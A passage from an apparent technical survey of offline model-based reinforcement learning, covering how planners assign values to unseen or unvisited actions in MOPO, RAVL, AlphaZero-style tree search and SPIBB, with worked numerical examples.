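Distances can also separate the states x and y from the earlier grouping example, where "try" earns 1.5 per step in x and wrecks the machine in y. In y, the planner borrows the value 15 from x and subtracts C times the distance between them. It turns back if this penalty exceeds about 4.8. But if x and y differ by a hairline crack that shifts the encoding by only 0.01, C must exceed about 480, which would rule out nearly all other borrowing.

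### What the performance bound requires

Shrestha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real value of the plan is at least

best possible value − 2 × (L × D + Q_max × ε)/(1 − γ), where ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2k))

- L is a smoothness limit. Take the real reward of a pair plus the discounted average of the model's values at its real next states. This quantity may differ by at most L × d between two pairs at distance d.
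- D is the largest average distance from any pair to its k nearest records.
- Q_max is the largest Q-value in the model.
- M is the number of different sets of k neighbours that can occur.

With γ = 0.9, L = 1 and D = 0.1, the distance term is 2. The term with ε covers chance variation in the recorded outcomes and is much larger. For four measurements, 100,000 records, k = 5 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the paper's growth rate for M gives an ε of about 2.1. The loss limit is then more than 40 times Q_max, so it guarantees nothing. Getting the ε term below Q_max would take about 13,300 neighbours, and using that many would bring in more distant ones and increase D. In a problem without randomness, the ε term drops out.

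In the distance term, D is a maximum over all pairs, so one remote pair can make the bound loose even if no good policy visits it. The pessimistic guarantees of the previous section needed coverage of only one good policy. L must also be large wherever value drops suddenly, as it does between x and y.

The formula depends on C only through L. In the proof, the error from borrowing ranges from −(L + C) × D to (L − C) × D, and C cancels when the proof adds the two magnitudes. But the upper limit is valid only if C is at most L. If C is larger, a pair right next to its records has almost no penalty, so the upper limit is close to 0 instead of negative. The same argument then gives (L + C) × D instead of 2L × D, so the possible loss grows with C, which agrees better with the experiments than the printed formula does.

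### The tests from 2020

The first experiment used CartPole, the pole-balancing task. Shrestha and colleagues gave the planner the true four-number state, so the quality of the encoding could not affect the results. They collected three datasets of 100,000 transitions: one from random policies, one from a well-trained policy and one from a mixture of good and bad policies. With k = 1, they varied C from 0 to 1,000,000.

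At C = 0, the plans were very poor on all three datasets, although 100,000 records is a lot for such a small problem. At very large C, the planner succeeded only on the data from the well-trained policy. With C at one million, a difference of 0.001 in distance outweighs 1,000 units of reward, so the planner stays as close to the records as it can. That works if nearly every recorded action was good, but the other two datasets contain many bad actions. Performance hardly changed for values of C between these extremes. Smaller datasets gave the same pattern.

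The second set of tests used eight Atari games. The encodings came from two networks trained on the same data, one with DQN, a standard method for learning Q-values, and the other with BCQ, an offline method that also learns to imitate the recorded actions. For each encoding, Shrestha and colleagues built six policies, one for each combination of three C values (1, 100 and one million) and two neighbourhood sizes. They played ten episodes of the real game with each policy and kept the best. On datasets of 2.5 million transitions, the best of the six did at least as well as the network that supplied the encoding in all but one case.

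The paper acknowledges that choosing among six policies in the real game isn't purely offline, and it also reports results for a single policy with C = 1, on datasets of 100,000 transitions. In most cases this policy matched or beat the network, but in Space Invaders, Q*bert and Atlantis it did significantly worse than BCQ when it used BCQ's encoding. Trying up to 20 policies often improved the results a lot, so the single-policy results are the relevant ones for someone who can't test a plan before using it.

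A third set of tests, in simulated rooms, showed an advantage of keeping an explicit table. To simulate a broken actuator, Shrestha and colleagues put a huge penalty on every left turn and solved the table again without retraining. The score fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. In another room, the planner usually took a short route past cones that carried a 10-point penalty if touched, and it averaged 0.42. After they added a 10 percent chance of a random action to the model, the planner took a longer route and averaged 0.72. The distance penalty presumably did little there because the records were close by, and it depends on distance from the data regardless of how much harm a small error would do.

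### A neural network returns a prediction for every pair

A nearest-neighbour model gives the distance from a state-action pair to the data behind its prediction, but a neural network's prediction does not show whether the pair is familiar or unseen. The network's implicit default for an unseen pair depends on its design, its random starting weights and its training on other pairs, and the planner can exploit any default that is too high.

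Such model exploitation still happens in current robotics. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a learned model to search for short corrections when a robot arm's usual controller stops making progress. They observe that implausible actions push the model outside its training data and produce errors that the search can exploit, so their search starts from the controller's own action and varies it only in directions common in the recorded actions. On ten simulated tasks, the corrections raised the average success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 percent, but Crosby and colleagues write that the restricted search reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

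### MOPO

An alternative is to leave the search free and lower the reward wherever the model may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, plan with

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

where u measures the model's uncertainty about the pair and λ sets the price. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the general form of such penalties.

The theory behind it starts from an exact formula for how much a model overestimates a policy's value. For each pair the policy visits in the model, the formula uses the difference between the average real value of the predicted next states and that of the true next states. The overestimate is γ times the discounted sum of these differences. If λ × u is at least γ times the difference at every pair, the penalised model does not overestimate the value of any policy.

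In the two-state problem, values lie between 0 and 20. If u is the share of next-state probability that the model may have assigned to the wrong states, the error in the expected next-state value is at most 20u, so λ = 0.9 × 20 = 18 is enough. A prediction that could be completely wrong, with u = 1, receives a penalty of 18, which cancels the largest possible contribution from the next state. Suppose a network predicts that "try" gives a reward of 2 and returns to T, and the reward prediction is reliable. Repeating "try" then has a value of (2 − 18u)/(1 − 0.9), and the planner leaves S only if u is below 0.049.

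Yu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's real value is at least any other policy's real value minus 2λ times that other policy's discounted total of u. If the best policy has u = 0.001 at every step, its total is 0.01 and the loss is at most 2 × 18 × 0.01 = 0.36. This guarantee depends only on the uncertainty along the best policy's path, so it doesn't require a condition to hold for every pair, as the DeepAveragers guarantee does. Unlike a HALT state, the penalty lets a simulated run continue through a short uncertain stretch.

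The guarantee requires a u that is never smaller than the true error, and nobody can compute one for a neural network. In practice, MOPO trains several networks that each predict an average outcome and a standard deviation, then sets u to the largest predicted standard deviation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ by hand.

Yu and colleagues tested disagreement among the networks as a separate variant of MOPO's penalty, though later descriptions often present it as the penalty MOPO uses. This variant sets u to the largest distance between one network's average prediction and the mean of all the networks' average predictions. The table gives average returns on four simulated robot tasks. In the jumping task, all the data came from a robot learning to run, and in the angled-running task, they came from a robot learning to run straight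 ahead.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, running | Walker, walking | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, running at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between averages | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

The penalty made no difference to the half-cheetah's average score on the task in the data. It mattered far more in the two tasks that required new behaviour, although the jumping scores without a penalty varied enormously between runs. In both tasks MOPO scored higher than the best episode in the dataset (1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for angled running), so it found useful behaviour outside the data. However, MOPO worked for the ant only at an angle of 45 degrees, not at 60 or 90.

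On eleven of twelve standard datasets, MOPO had a higher average score than the unpenalised method it builds on, though many of the differences were small compared with the spread between runs. On the twelfth, a hopper dataset, MOPO scored 23.7 and the unpenalised method scored 56.0.

### When disagreement is a poor sign of error

Networks with different random starting weights all fit the same training data but can disagree on other inputs. *UNIQ* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which disagreement was low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable way to detect missing data, but it can fail as a measure of error.

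Networks can all be wrong in the same way, because they share the same data and usually the same design, so they may extrapolate alike. Suppose five networks learn about "try" from the 100 records in x. If the measurement that distinguishes y from x never varied in those records, all five may ignore it and predict a reward of 1.5 in y. Their disagreement would then be near zero in y, even though "try" breaks the machine there.

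A predicted standard deviation has the opposite weakness because it also includes randomness that no amount of data would remove. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes MOPO's penalty as a measure of this kind of randomness. Suppose an action pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. After a million records, its average reward is known to be 1, but the standard deviation is also 1, so a penalty with λ = 1 removes the entire reward. Disagreement between the networks' averages would correctly be close to zero here.

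Both measures are also in the wrong units. They describe differences in predicted states, while planning depends on the resulting error in value. A single value of λ has to cover both the middle of a road, where an uncertainty of one centimetre is harmless, and the edge of a cliff, where it is serious.

*Revisiting Design Choices* adds that making a neural network's estimated uncertainty match its actual errors is notoriously hard. It is harder still offline, because the new policy visits different pairs from those in the data. Held-out records come from the same log, so checking the match on them doesn't show whether it holds for the pairs the new policy visits. The paper also notes reports of better results from methods that ignore model uncertainty and lower the Q-values directly.

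Even when disagreement correctly identifies an unseen pair, the penalty can prevent the planner from choosing a good plan. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The data cover only the first machine, which pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise pays nothing. Their networks disagreed about ten times as much on the second machine as on the first. If u is the disagreement on the first machine, the penalty on the second is larger by about 9λu. The second machine's average payout can be at most 0.5 higher, so if predictions stay in the possible range, any λ above about 0.5/(9u) makes the planner choose the first machine, however good the second one is.

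Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, found the same problem in a small navigation task. The data covered a strip through the middle of a square, and high rewards lay in one corner. MOPO's agent never reached the corner, because the penalty grew with distance from the strip.

Their remedy uses two policies. The first plans with the sign of the penalty reversed, so it seeks out state-action pairs the model is uncertain about. The second trains on those simulated transitions, relabelled with the ordinary penalised reward. The second policy is therefore still pessimistic, but its training includes regions far from the data that a pessimistic policy would not have simulated.

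In the small task, this agent reached the corner. On standard datasets, the method scored about 30 percent higher overall than the pessimistic baseline, but on the hopper's random data it scored 9.2, while MOPO scored 31.7. The method also relies on the model predicting well somewhat beyond the data, which Zhai and colleagues expect only for state-action pairs fairly close to the data.

### States whose values are never trained

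MOPO and most of its successors do not solve the whole model. They repeat a cycle in which they simulate short runs from recorded states, then train a second neural network to estimate Q-values from the simulated transitions. For a transition from s to s′, training moves the Q-value at s towards

reward + γ × the network's current Q-value at s′

The runs are short because errors in the model accumulate from step to step. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out a side effect of short runs. A state that can be reached on the last step, but no earlier under any policy, appears in the training data as s′ but never as s. The program uses that state's Q-value as a target but never corrects it, so the default is whatever the network happens to output.

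This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose the simulator of the two-state problem is exact, but every run starts in S and lasts one step. The simulator would return the right results for "back" and "try", but no run takes an action in T. If the Q-network outputs 15 for T, "go" is worth 13.5 and the policy leaves S. Raising the value of "go" may also raise the network's output for T, which raises the target again. If runs lasted two steps, some would take an action in T, and training would correct its value.

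In 2020, Angelotti and colleagues described the earlier view that errors in the backups would come from the model and not directly from poorly sampled regions, since a model can simulate any pair. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping everything else the same. An exact simulator has no uncertainty, so all the penalties based on model uncertainty become zero. The table gives scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The last column is for RAVL, Sims and colleagues' own method.

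| Robot and data | Penalised method, learned model | Penalised method, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
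| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With the true simulator, scores fell by more than 80 percent on five of the nine datasets, which fits the statement in the paper's abstract that existing methods "completely fail" in that setting. But the half-cheetah's scores fell little or not at all on two datasets and by 22 percent on the third.

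Sims and colleagues also checked whether inflated reward predictions could explain the failures with learned models. Without a penalty, estimated Q-values grew beyond 10 billion. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in these tests, Q-values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones.

The most direct evidence comes from a small task in which a point moves around a plane. Learning collapsed when runs lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30, even though the simulator was exact. Sims and colleagues then corrected the network's values only at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states used in training. This was enough for the agent to learn a good policy.

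RAVL trains several Q-networks, usually ten, and uses their lowest output as the value of the next state. The outputs are close together at well-trained states, so taking the lowest changes little. At edge-of-reach states they are scattered, and the lowest is a pessimistic default that drops further as the spread grows. If ten outputs for T are normally distributed around 15 with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest is about 7.3 on average, and the policy stays in S. With a standard deviation of 1, the lowest is about 13.5 on average, "go" is worth 12.1, and the policy leaves S.

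For this reason RAVL includes a term that makes the networks differ more. Sims and colleagues tuned the term's weight for each dataset, choosing from four values in the tests with the true simulator. The penalised methods had no comparable setting to tune, because with zero uncertainty their penalty is zero at any weight. The tuning gives RAVL some advantage in the table, but is unlikely to explain differences as large as 7 against 100.

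With learned models, RAVL roughly matched the best earlier methods without any penalty for model uncertainty. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties had worked mainly by accident, because uncertain pairs and edge-of-reach states both tend to lie far from the data. They found moderate correlations, from 0.27 to 0.49, between MOPO's penalty and the spread of the Q-networks. They note that models for these benchmarks are very accurate over short runs, so model error may matter more elsewhere. In tests with images instead of measurements, they kept a model penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

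The problem comes from incomplete training, so it doesn't affect planners that back up every row of a table. DeepAveragers can overrate a state-action pair whose neighbours are misleading, but it replaces the starting value of every state in the table.

Ni and colleagues extend the analysis to much longer simulated runs, in which discounting shrinks the effect of the untrained value at the end. Two other papers from 2026 change how the penalty is applied. *UNIQ* subtracts a multiple of the Q-networks' spread from their average value instead of penalising the model. It sets the size of the penalty by conformal calibration, a statistical technique that normally uses held-out data to choose an error margin. Such a margin is reliable for new cases that resemble the held-out ones, but unseen pairs may not.

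*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies offline, each with a different balance between predicted return and uncertainty, instead of choosing a single λ. Once the agent can act again, the method chooses among these policies state by state. It measures uncertainty by the largest predicted standard deviation, as MOPO did, and the paper cautions that both the predicted return and the uncertainty may be wrong outside the data. A purely offline planner would still have to choose the level of pessimism in advance.

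## Actions not yet visited in tree search

The defaults described so far fill gaps in the data. In tree search, a planner can also lack a value for an action because it hasn't simulated that action yet, even if the data contain thousands of records of it. The planner simulates one sequence of actions at a time and must choose what to simulate next before it has tried everything. Programmers call the default value for an unsimulated action its first-play urgency.

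### Unsimulated and unrecorded actions

An action is unvisited if the current search has not yet simulated it, whether or not the data contains that state-action pair. The search can also visit an action whose pair is unseen, meaning absent from the data.

| | Pair has records | Pair has no records |
|---|---|---|
| Search has simulated the action | estimate based on data | the model's guess |
| Search has not simulated the action | stand-in, which one simulation replaces with an estimate based on data | stand-in, which one simulation replaces with a guess |

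Suppose a neural network learned the two-state problem from data with no record of "try", and it predicts that "try" gives a reward of 2 and returns to T. A search can simulate "try" 100 times and report a high average value with a visit count of 100, even though the data contain no trial of it. The visit count measures how often the search simulated the action, so avoiding unseen pairs requires a separate signal, such as the penalties in the previous section.

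MuZero, a DeepMind planner that learns its own model, has both kinds of gap. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) describes MuZero's three learned functions. The first compresses the observations so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and one value for the whole state.

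None of these functions directly gives a value for each action. To get an action's value, the program has to apply the second function to the action and the third to the result, and it does this for only one new action per simulation. A 19-by-19 Go board has 362 possible actions, so a search that spreads 400 simulations over several moves ahead leaves most actions in the tree unvisited.

Like other neural networks, the second function returns a prediction for any action, recorded or not, so the search can't distinguish unseen state-action pairs from recorded ones.

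### One selection step

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. In each simulation, the program follows actions down the tree until it reaches one it has not tried, adds the resulting state to the tree, and averages that state's estimated value into every action on the path. At each state on the way down, AlphaZero (MuZero's predecessor, which knew the rules of its games) picks the action with the highest score:

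score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that took action a.
- P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives the action, also called its prior.
- N is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, and N(a) is the number that took action a.
- c sets the weight of exploration.

For an unvisited action, the exploration term is c × P(a) × √N, but Q(a) has no simulations to average, so the program must use a default value. Older searches without a policy network avoided the problem by trying every action once before comparing them, which takes too much computation when there are hundreds of actions.

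Suppose a game position has three possible moves, with values from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and c is 1. After nine simulations, the scores are as follows.

| Move | Prior | Simulations | Average value | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.214 | 0.514 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | none | 0.6 | 0.6 + stand-in |

If the default value for an unvisited action is 0, the value of a draw, C scores 0.6 and the search tries it next. If the default is −1, C scores −0.4 and the search returns to A. If the averages for A and B then stay the same, the search doesn't try C until its 49th simulation, so a search that stops after 40 simulations never tries it.

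A low default value delays an action but doesn't rule it out forever, because the exploration term grows with √N, whereas nothing ever corrects a pessimistic default in an offline model. The delay can still be very long for an action with a low prior. If action C had a prior of 0.01, the search would need about 17,000 simulations before trying it.

### A constant, the parent's value, or less

Cazenave's *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes two problems with using a constant as the default value for unvisited moves. If the constant is too high, the program tries every move at a state before looking further ahead, so the search stays shallow. If it is too low, the program takes a long time to try anything except the first good move it finds. A constant in the middle of the range can cause both problems, since it is too low when the player is winning and too high when the player is losing.

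A default value based on the state's own value adjusts to the position. Here the state's value is the average over the nine simulations, 0.233, which gives C a score of 0.833. Cazenave uses this average, while some other programs use the best average among the visited moves, which is 0.3 here.

The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, which began as a reproduction of AlphaZero, uses the parent's value minus a reduction. According to its *Alphazero Primer*, the reduction depends on the sum of the priors of all moves visited so far. The reasoning is that unexplored moves tend to have lower priors and are therefore probably worse. If the reduction were half that sum, C would get a stand-in of 0.233 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.167 and a score of 0.433, so the search would return to A.

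In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) use different rules for different games. For Atari games, they average the visited actions' values to encourage exploration. For Go and Othello, they divide the sum of those values by the number of visited actions plus one, which they describe as adding one imaginary losing result. For C this gives 0.4/3 = 0.133. But the imaginary result adds 0 to the sum, which is a loss on a scale from 0 to 1 but a draw on a scale from −1 to 1, where it would raise the stand-in whenever the average is negative.

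Cazenave compared three settings in Go by playing 400 games for each combination of setting and search length. The opponent always used the average value of the explored moves. The constant was 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Evaluations per move | Wins when the stand-in is the best visited average |
|---|---|
| 32 | 37.75% |
| 64 | 34.50% |
| 128 | 32.75% |
| 256 | 31.50% |
| 512 | 27.25% |

Search with the constant won only 13 percent of its games at 32 evaluations and 1.75 percent in the longest searches for which Cazenave reports a result. The standard error is below 2.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain these gaps. However, the test used one network and one game, and it included neither a constant equal to a loss nor Leela's reduction.

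### Is AlphaZero's zero a loss or a draw?

Two pages from the Leela Chess Zero project give different default values for actions AlphaZero has not yet visited. The *Primer* gives 0, "i.e. draw value". *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1*, written in 2018 just after DeepMind published its final AlphaZero paper and pseudocode, gives −1, meaning that AlphaZero treats unvisited positions as lost.

Both pages describe the same default value of zero, but on different scales. According to the 2018 page, an early version of the AlphaZero paper led readers to think that search values ran from −1 to 1, but the pseudocode showed that a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. On that scale zero is a loss, which is −1 on Leela's scale. The *Primer* interprets the zero on the scale from −1 to 1, where it would be a draw.

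The 2018 page describes the search correctly. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives AlphaZero's selection rule with values between 0 and 1 and a value of zero for unvisited actions. Three of that paper's authors also worked on AlphaZero. In the example above, the search tries C on its 10th simulation under one account and on its 49th under the other.

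The exploration constant, like the default value, depends on the scale of the values, so copying either to a program with a different scale changes the search. Leela's values cover a range twice as wide as AlphaZero's, so its developers had to double AlphaZero's constant to get the same balance between exploration and exploitation.

MuZero rescales the values in its search so that the lowest found so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, because rewards in Atari games have no fixed range. If the program gives unvisited actions a value of 0 after rescaling, they get the lowest value in the range, whereas a 0 inserted before rescaling would be the best value in the tree if every other value were negative. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, report that mctx, DeepMind's published search library, inserts the 0 after rescaling.

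### Completed Q-values

The search also produces training data for the policy network, and unvisited actions need values in that data too. AlphaZero trains the network to match the share of simulations each action received, so an unvisited action gets a target of zero. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this can make the policy worse when there are few simulations.

Gumbel MuZero gives every action a value before computing the training target. A visited action keeps its value from the search, and an unvisited one gets the average value of the current policy in that state. These are the completed Q-values. The new policy multiplies each action's old probability by an exponential factor that grows with its completed Q-value, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

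An unvisited action has zero advantage over the current policy, so it gains probability only if other actions lose it. This improves the policy, and the proof is short when only one action has been visited. If that action's value is above the policy's average, it is also above the average of the other actions, so moving probability to it from the others, in proportion to what they had, raises the policy's average. If its value is below the policy's average, moving probability away from it also raises the average.

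The proof assumes exact values, but the program has only an estimate of the policy's average. Danihelka and colleagues combine the network's value for the state, v, with the values of the visited actions:

mixed value = (v + N × m) / (1 + N)

m = (sum of P(a) × Q(a) over visited actions) / (sum of P(a) over visited actions)

In the example, m is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1)/0.8 = 0.225. If v is 0.1, the mixed value is (0.1 + 9 × 0.225)/10 = 0.2125, which becomes C's completed value. The formula reduces the effect of a bad network estimate. If v were 0.9, using it directly would make C look three times as good as A, but the mixed value would be 0.29. In tests on 9-by-9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues found that the mixed value worked better than the network's value alone.

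C's probability depends on how strongly the program weights the values. With the settings for Go and chess, the exponent in this example is 56 times the value, and C drops from 20 percent to 0.3 percent. The Atari settings would multiply the value by only 5.6, giving a new policy of 69 percent A, 14 percent B and 17 percent C. Those settings apply to rescaled values, but this example uses the values as they are.

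Gumbel MuZero learned 9-by-9 Go reliably with two simulations per move, while MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer. Gumbel MuZero also changes how the search selects actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to completed Q-values alone.

### When zero worked better

Hamrick and colleagues instead got better results by setting the values of unvisited actions to zero than by setting them to the network's value for the state, though they give no figures for the comparison. This was for the policy update they used to study small search budgets, which also multiplies old probabilities by an exponential factor, with an exponent of ten times the value. They call zero a poor estimate in general, but suggest that it helps because unvisited actions usually have low priors, and perhaps the update shouldn't reinforce them without good evidence.

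In the example, the update assigns C a probability of 1.8 percent if its default value is zero and 4.8 percent if it is the network's value of 0.1. If every value in the example were 0.5 lower, using the network's value would still give C 4.8 percent, but a default of zero would give it 73 percent. A default of zero therefore discourages unvisited actions only when the visited actions have positive values.

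Hamrick and colleagues also warn that assigning zero to unvisited actions biases the policy update, and they leave the correction to later work. Suppose actions A and B are both worth 0.1, and C, which is unvisited, is really worth 1. The current policy earns 0.28 on average. Assigning zero to C makes the policy worse, lowering its average to 0.18. If C instead gets a completed value of exactly 0.28, the updated policy earns 0.64.

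The two findings are compatible. Hamrick and colleagues found the network's value worse than zero, and Danihelka and colleagues found it worse than the mixed value, but neither result shows whether zero or the mixed value is better. A program with few simulations and reliable priors may benefit from the bias against unvisited actions, because most of those actions are bad.

### Training on all actions, acting on visited ones

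In May 2026, Oren and colleagues argued that completed values are sound for improving a policy in training but risky for choosing a real move, because they can produce a policy that puts a large probability on unvisited actions. If the program samples its move from that policy, it may play an action it has never examined. They warn that this could be catastrophic where a single bad move ends the episode, such as a step off a cliff or a move that immediately loses a board game.

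A single poor simulation can shift almost all of the new policy's probability to unvisited actions. Suppose the network estimates a state's value at 0.2, and the search has run one simulation, of an action with a prior of 0.3, which returned 0. The mixed value assigned to every unvisited action is then 0.1, higher than the visited action's 0. With the Go settings, the new policy puts 99.7 percent of its probability on unvisited actions. This is a reasonable training target because it moves the network away from an action that did worse than expected, but using the same policy to select moves would almost guarantee choosing an action the search has not examined.

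Oren and colleagues therefore use two policies. The policy used as the training target keeps the completed values for all actions. The policy used for acting sets the probability of every unvisited action to zero and rescales the rest, so the Atari-style policy above becomes 84 percent A and 16 percent B. They also use this restricted policy to compute the value of the current state, which keeps stand-ins out of that estimate. In their training experiment, they sample from the unrestricted policy for the first eight moves of each game.

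Gumbel MuZero has a similar safeguard. It plays either the action its search recommends, which is always a visited one, or an action sampled in proportion to visit counts. The restriction by Oren and colleagues gives the same protection but weights the visited actions by their priors and values instead of their counts. In 9-by-9 Go, they compared choosing moves with the improved policy to choosing the most visited move, so the comparison doesn't measure what the restriction itself contributes.

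Acting only on visited actions also makes the result depend on which actions the search visits. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the search visits only the two most likely actions, the chosen action is worth 0, whereas sampling an action from the priors without any search would yield 0.2 on average. They propose sampling the actions to visit from the priors without replacement. With two simulations, the third action is then visited 49 percent of the time.

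The restriction resembles deleting actions that have no data, but it checks the search's visit count instead of the dataset. In the two-state problem, "try" passes after a single simulation, even though the dataset has no record of what it does.

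## Leaving out untried actions or copying a trusted policy

A planner can avoid inventing values by removing every action that the dataset doesn't record for the current group of states. In the earlier two-state problem, deleting "try" leaves T worth 9, and the planner stays in S. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) set every transition probability of a pair without data to zero and note that this disables the action. The planner must also skip the action when it looks for the largest value, or the zeros act as a default.

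### When no action remains, or only bad ones

A group with no recorded actions still needs a default unless the planner deletes the group and every action that ever led to it. These deletions can spread. Suppose the log is a single run through ten different states that stops on reaching the tenth. The tenth state has no recorded action, so the planner deletes it and the only action in the ninth. The ninth then has no action either, and the deletions continue back to the start. In a larger log, the planner deletes a good action even if only one in 1,000 of its records ends in a group with no recorded actions.

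Deletion also forces the planner to use a bad action in a state where the log contains no others. Suppose the only recorded action in T breaks the machine, which then earns 0 forever. The planner avoids T when it can, but if a disturbance puts it there, the planner breaks the machine. With any default above 0 for "try", the planner would have chosen "try" instead.

A third weakness is that a single record is enough to keep an action, even if its outcome was lucky. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that many offline methods limit errors from such weakly represented actions by keeping the policy close to actions the data support. If the policy that produced the data is available, the planner can copy it wherever there are too few records.

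### Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) developed this idea into an algorithm called SPIBB, which takes a dataset, the baseline policy that collected it and a threshold N.

1. Estimate rewards and transitions by counting.
2. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N records.
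3. Give each marked pair the same probability that the baseline gives it.
4. Compute the Q-values of the current policy in the estimated model.
5. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest Q-value.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose an operator in S stays or goes with equal probability, and in T takes "back" 95 percent of the time and "try" 5 percent. The log has 57 records of "back" and three of "try". All three "try" records show a reward of 2 and a return to T, but each "try" also has a 30 percent chance of breaking the machine for good. Three tries without a breakdown are plausible, with a probability of 0.7³, or 34 percent.

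A planner that relies on the counts values "try" at 20, so it leaves S for an expected value of 18. The plan is actually worth 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.63) = 4.9. With N = 20, SPIBB marks "try" as having too few records and keeps its probability at 5 percent, which leaves 95 percent for "back". Both actions in S have enough records, so SPIBB can choose freely between them. In the model, leaving is worth about 8.2 and staying is worth 10, so the new policy always stays. It actually earns 10 from S, while the operator earns about 3.6.

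SPIBB couldn't change the policy in T, because moving probability requires at least two well-sampled actions. It therefore kept the operator's 5 percent probability of trying, which makes T's true value 8.93 instead of 9.

Laroche and colleagues also describe a relaxed version, in which the new policy may give a marked action less probability than the baseline does, but never more.

| Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
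|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | no | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The average estimated value rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 with SPIBB and 3.2 with the relaxed version. An unrestricted planner would always take the last action, which has an estimated value of 4 that is based on few records. The relaxed version lacks SPIBB's guarantee, but it did better in most of the experiments.

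### The guarantee relative to the baseline

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's real value is at least the baseline's real value minus ζ, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2KA × 2^K/δ)) − G

V is the largest absolute value any policy can have, K is the number of states, and A is the number of actions. G is the model's predicted improvement over the baseline.

An earlier theorem required every pair in the dataset to have N records, which almost never happens. SPIBB needs them only for the pairs whose probabilities it changes. The proof combines each well-sampled action with any marked actions that the operator takes directly afterwards. In the example, the log has only three records of "try" but dozens of "go" followed by whatever the operator did next, which is enough to estimate "go" together with the operator's habit in T. This works only if the baseline collected the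 data, because another policy's records would reflect a different habit.

The formula is far too loose for practical thresholds. With N = 20 and a 5 percent chance of failure, its first term is about 643 in the two-state problem, where no value exceeds 20. Reducing this term to 1 would take about 8.3 million records per pair. This is partly because of the factor 2^K, which makes the required threshold grow in proportion to the number of states. Engelen and colleagues give a newer bound that grows only with the logarithm of that number. For 1,000 states, four actions, a 5 percent chance of failure and a first term of 1, it lowers the required threshold by a factor of about 33.

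People still usually pick N by hand. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that guaranteeing improvement through every state-action pair takes a substantial amount of data, and presents SPIBB as the practical alternative.

### Experiments with thin data

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid with four actions. The agent moves in the chosen direction 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips. Reaching the far corner earns a reward of 1. After discounting, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets of each size and looked at the average result and the average of the worst 1 percent.

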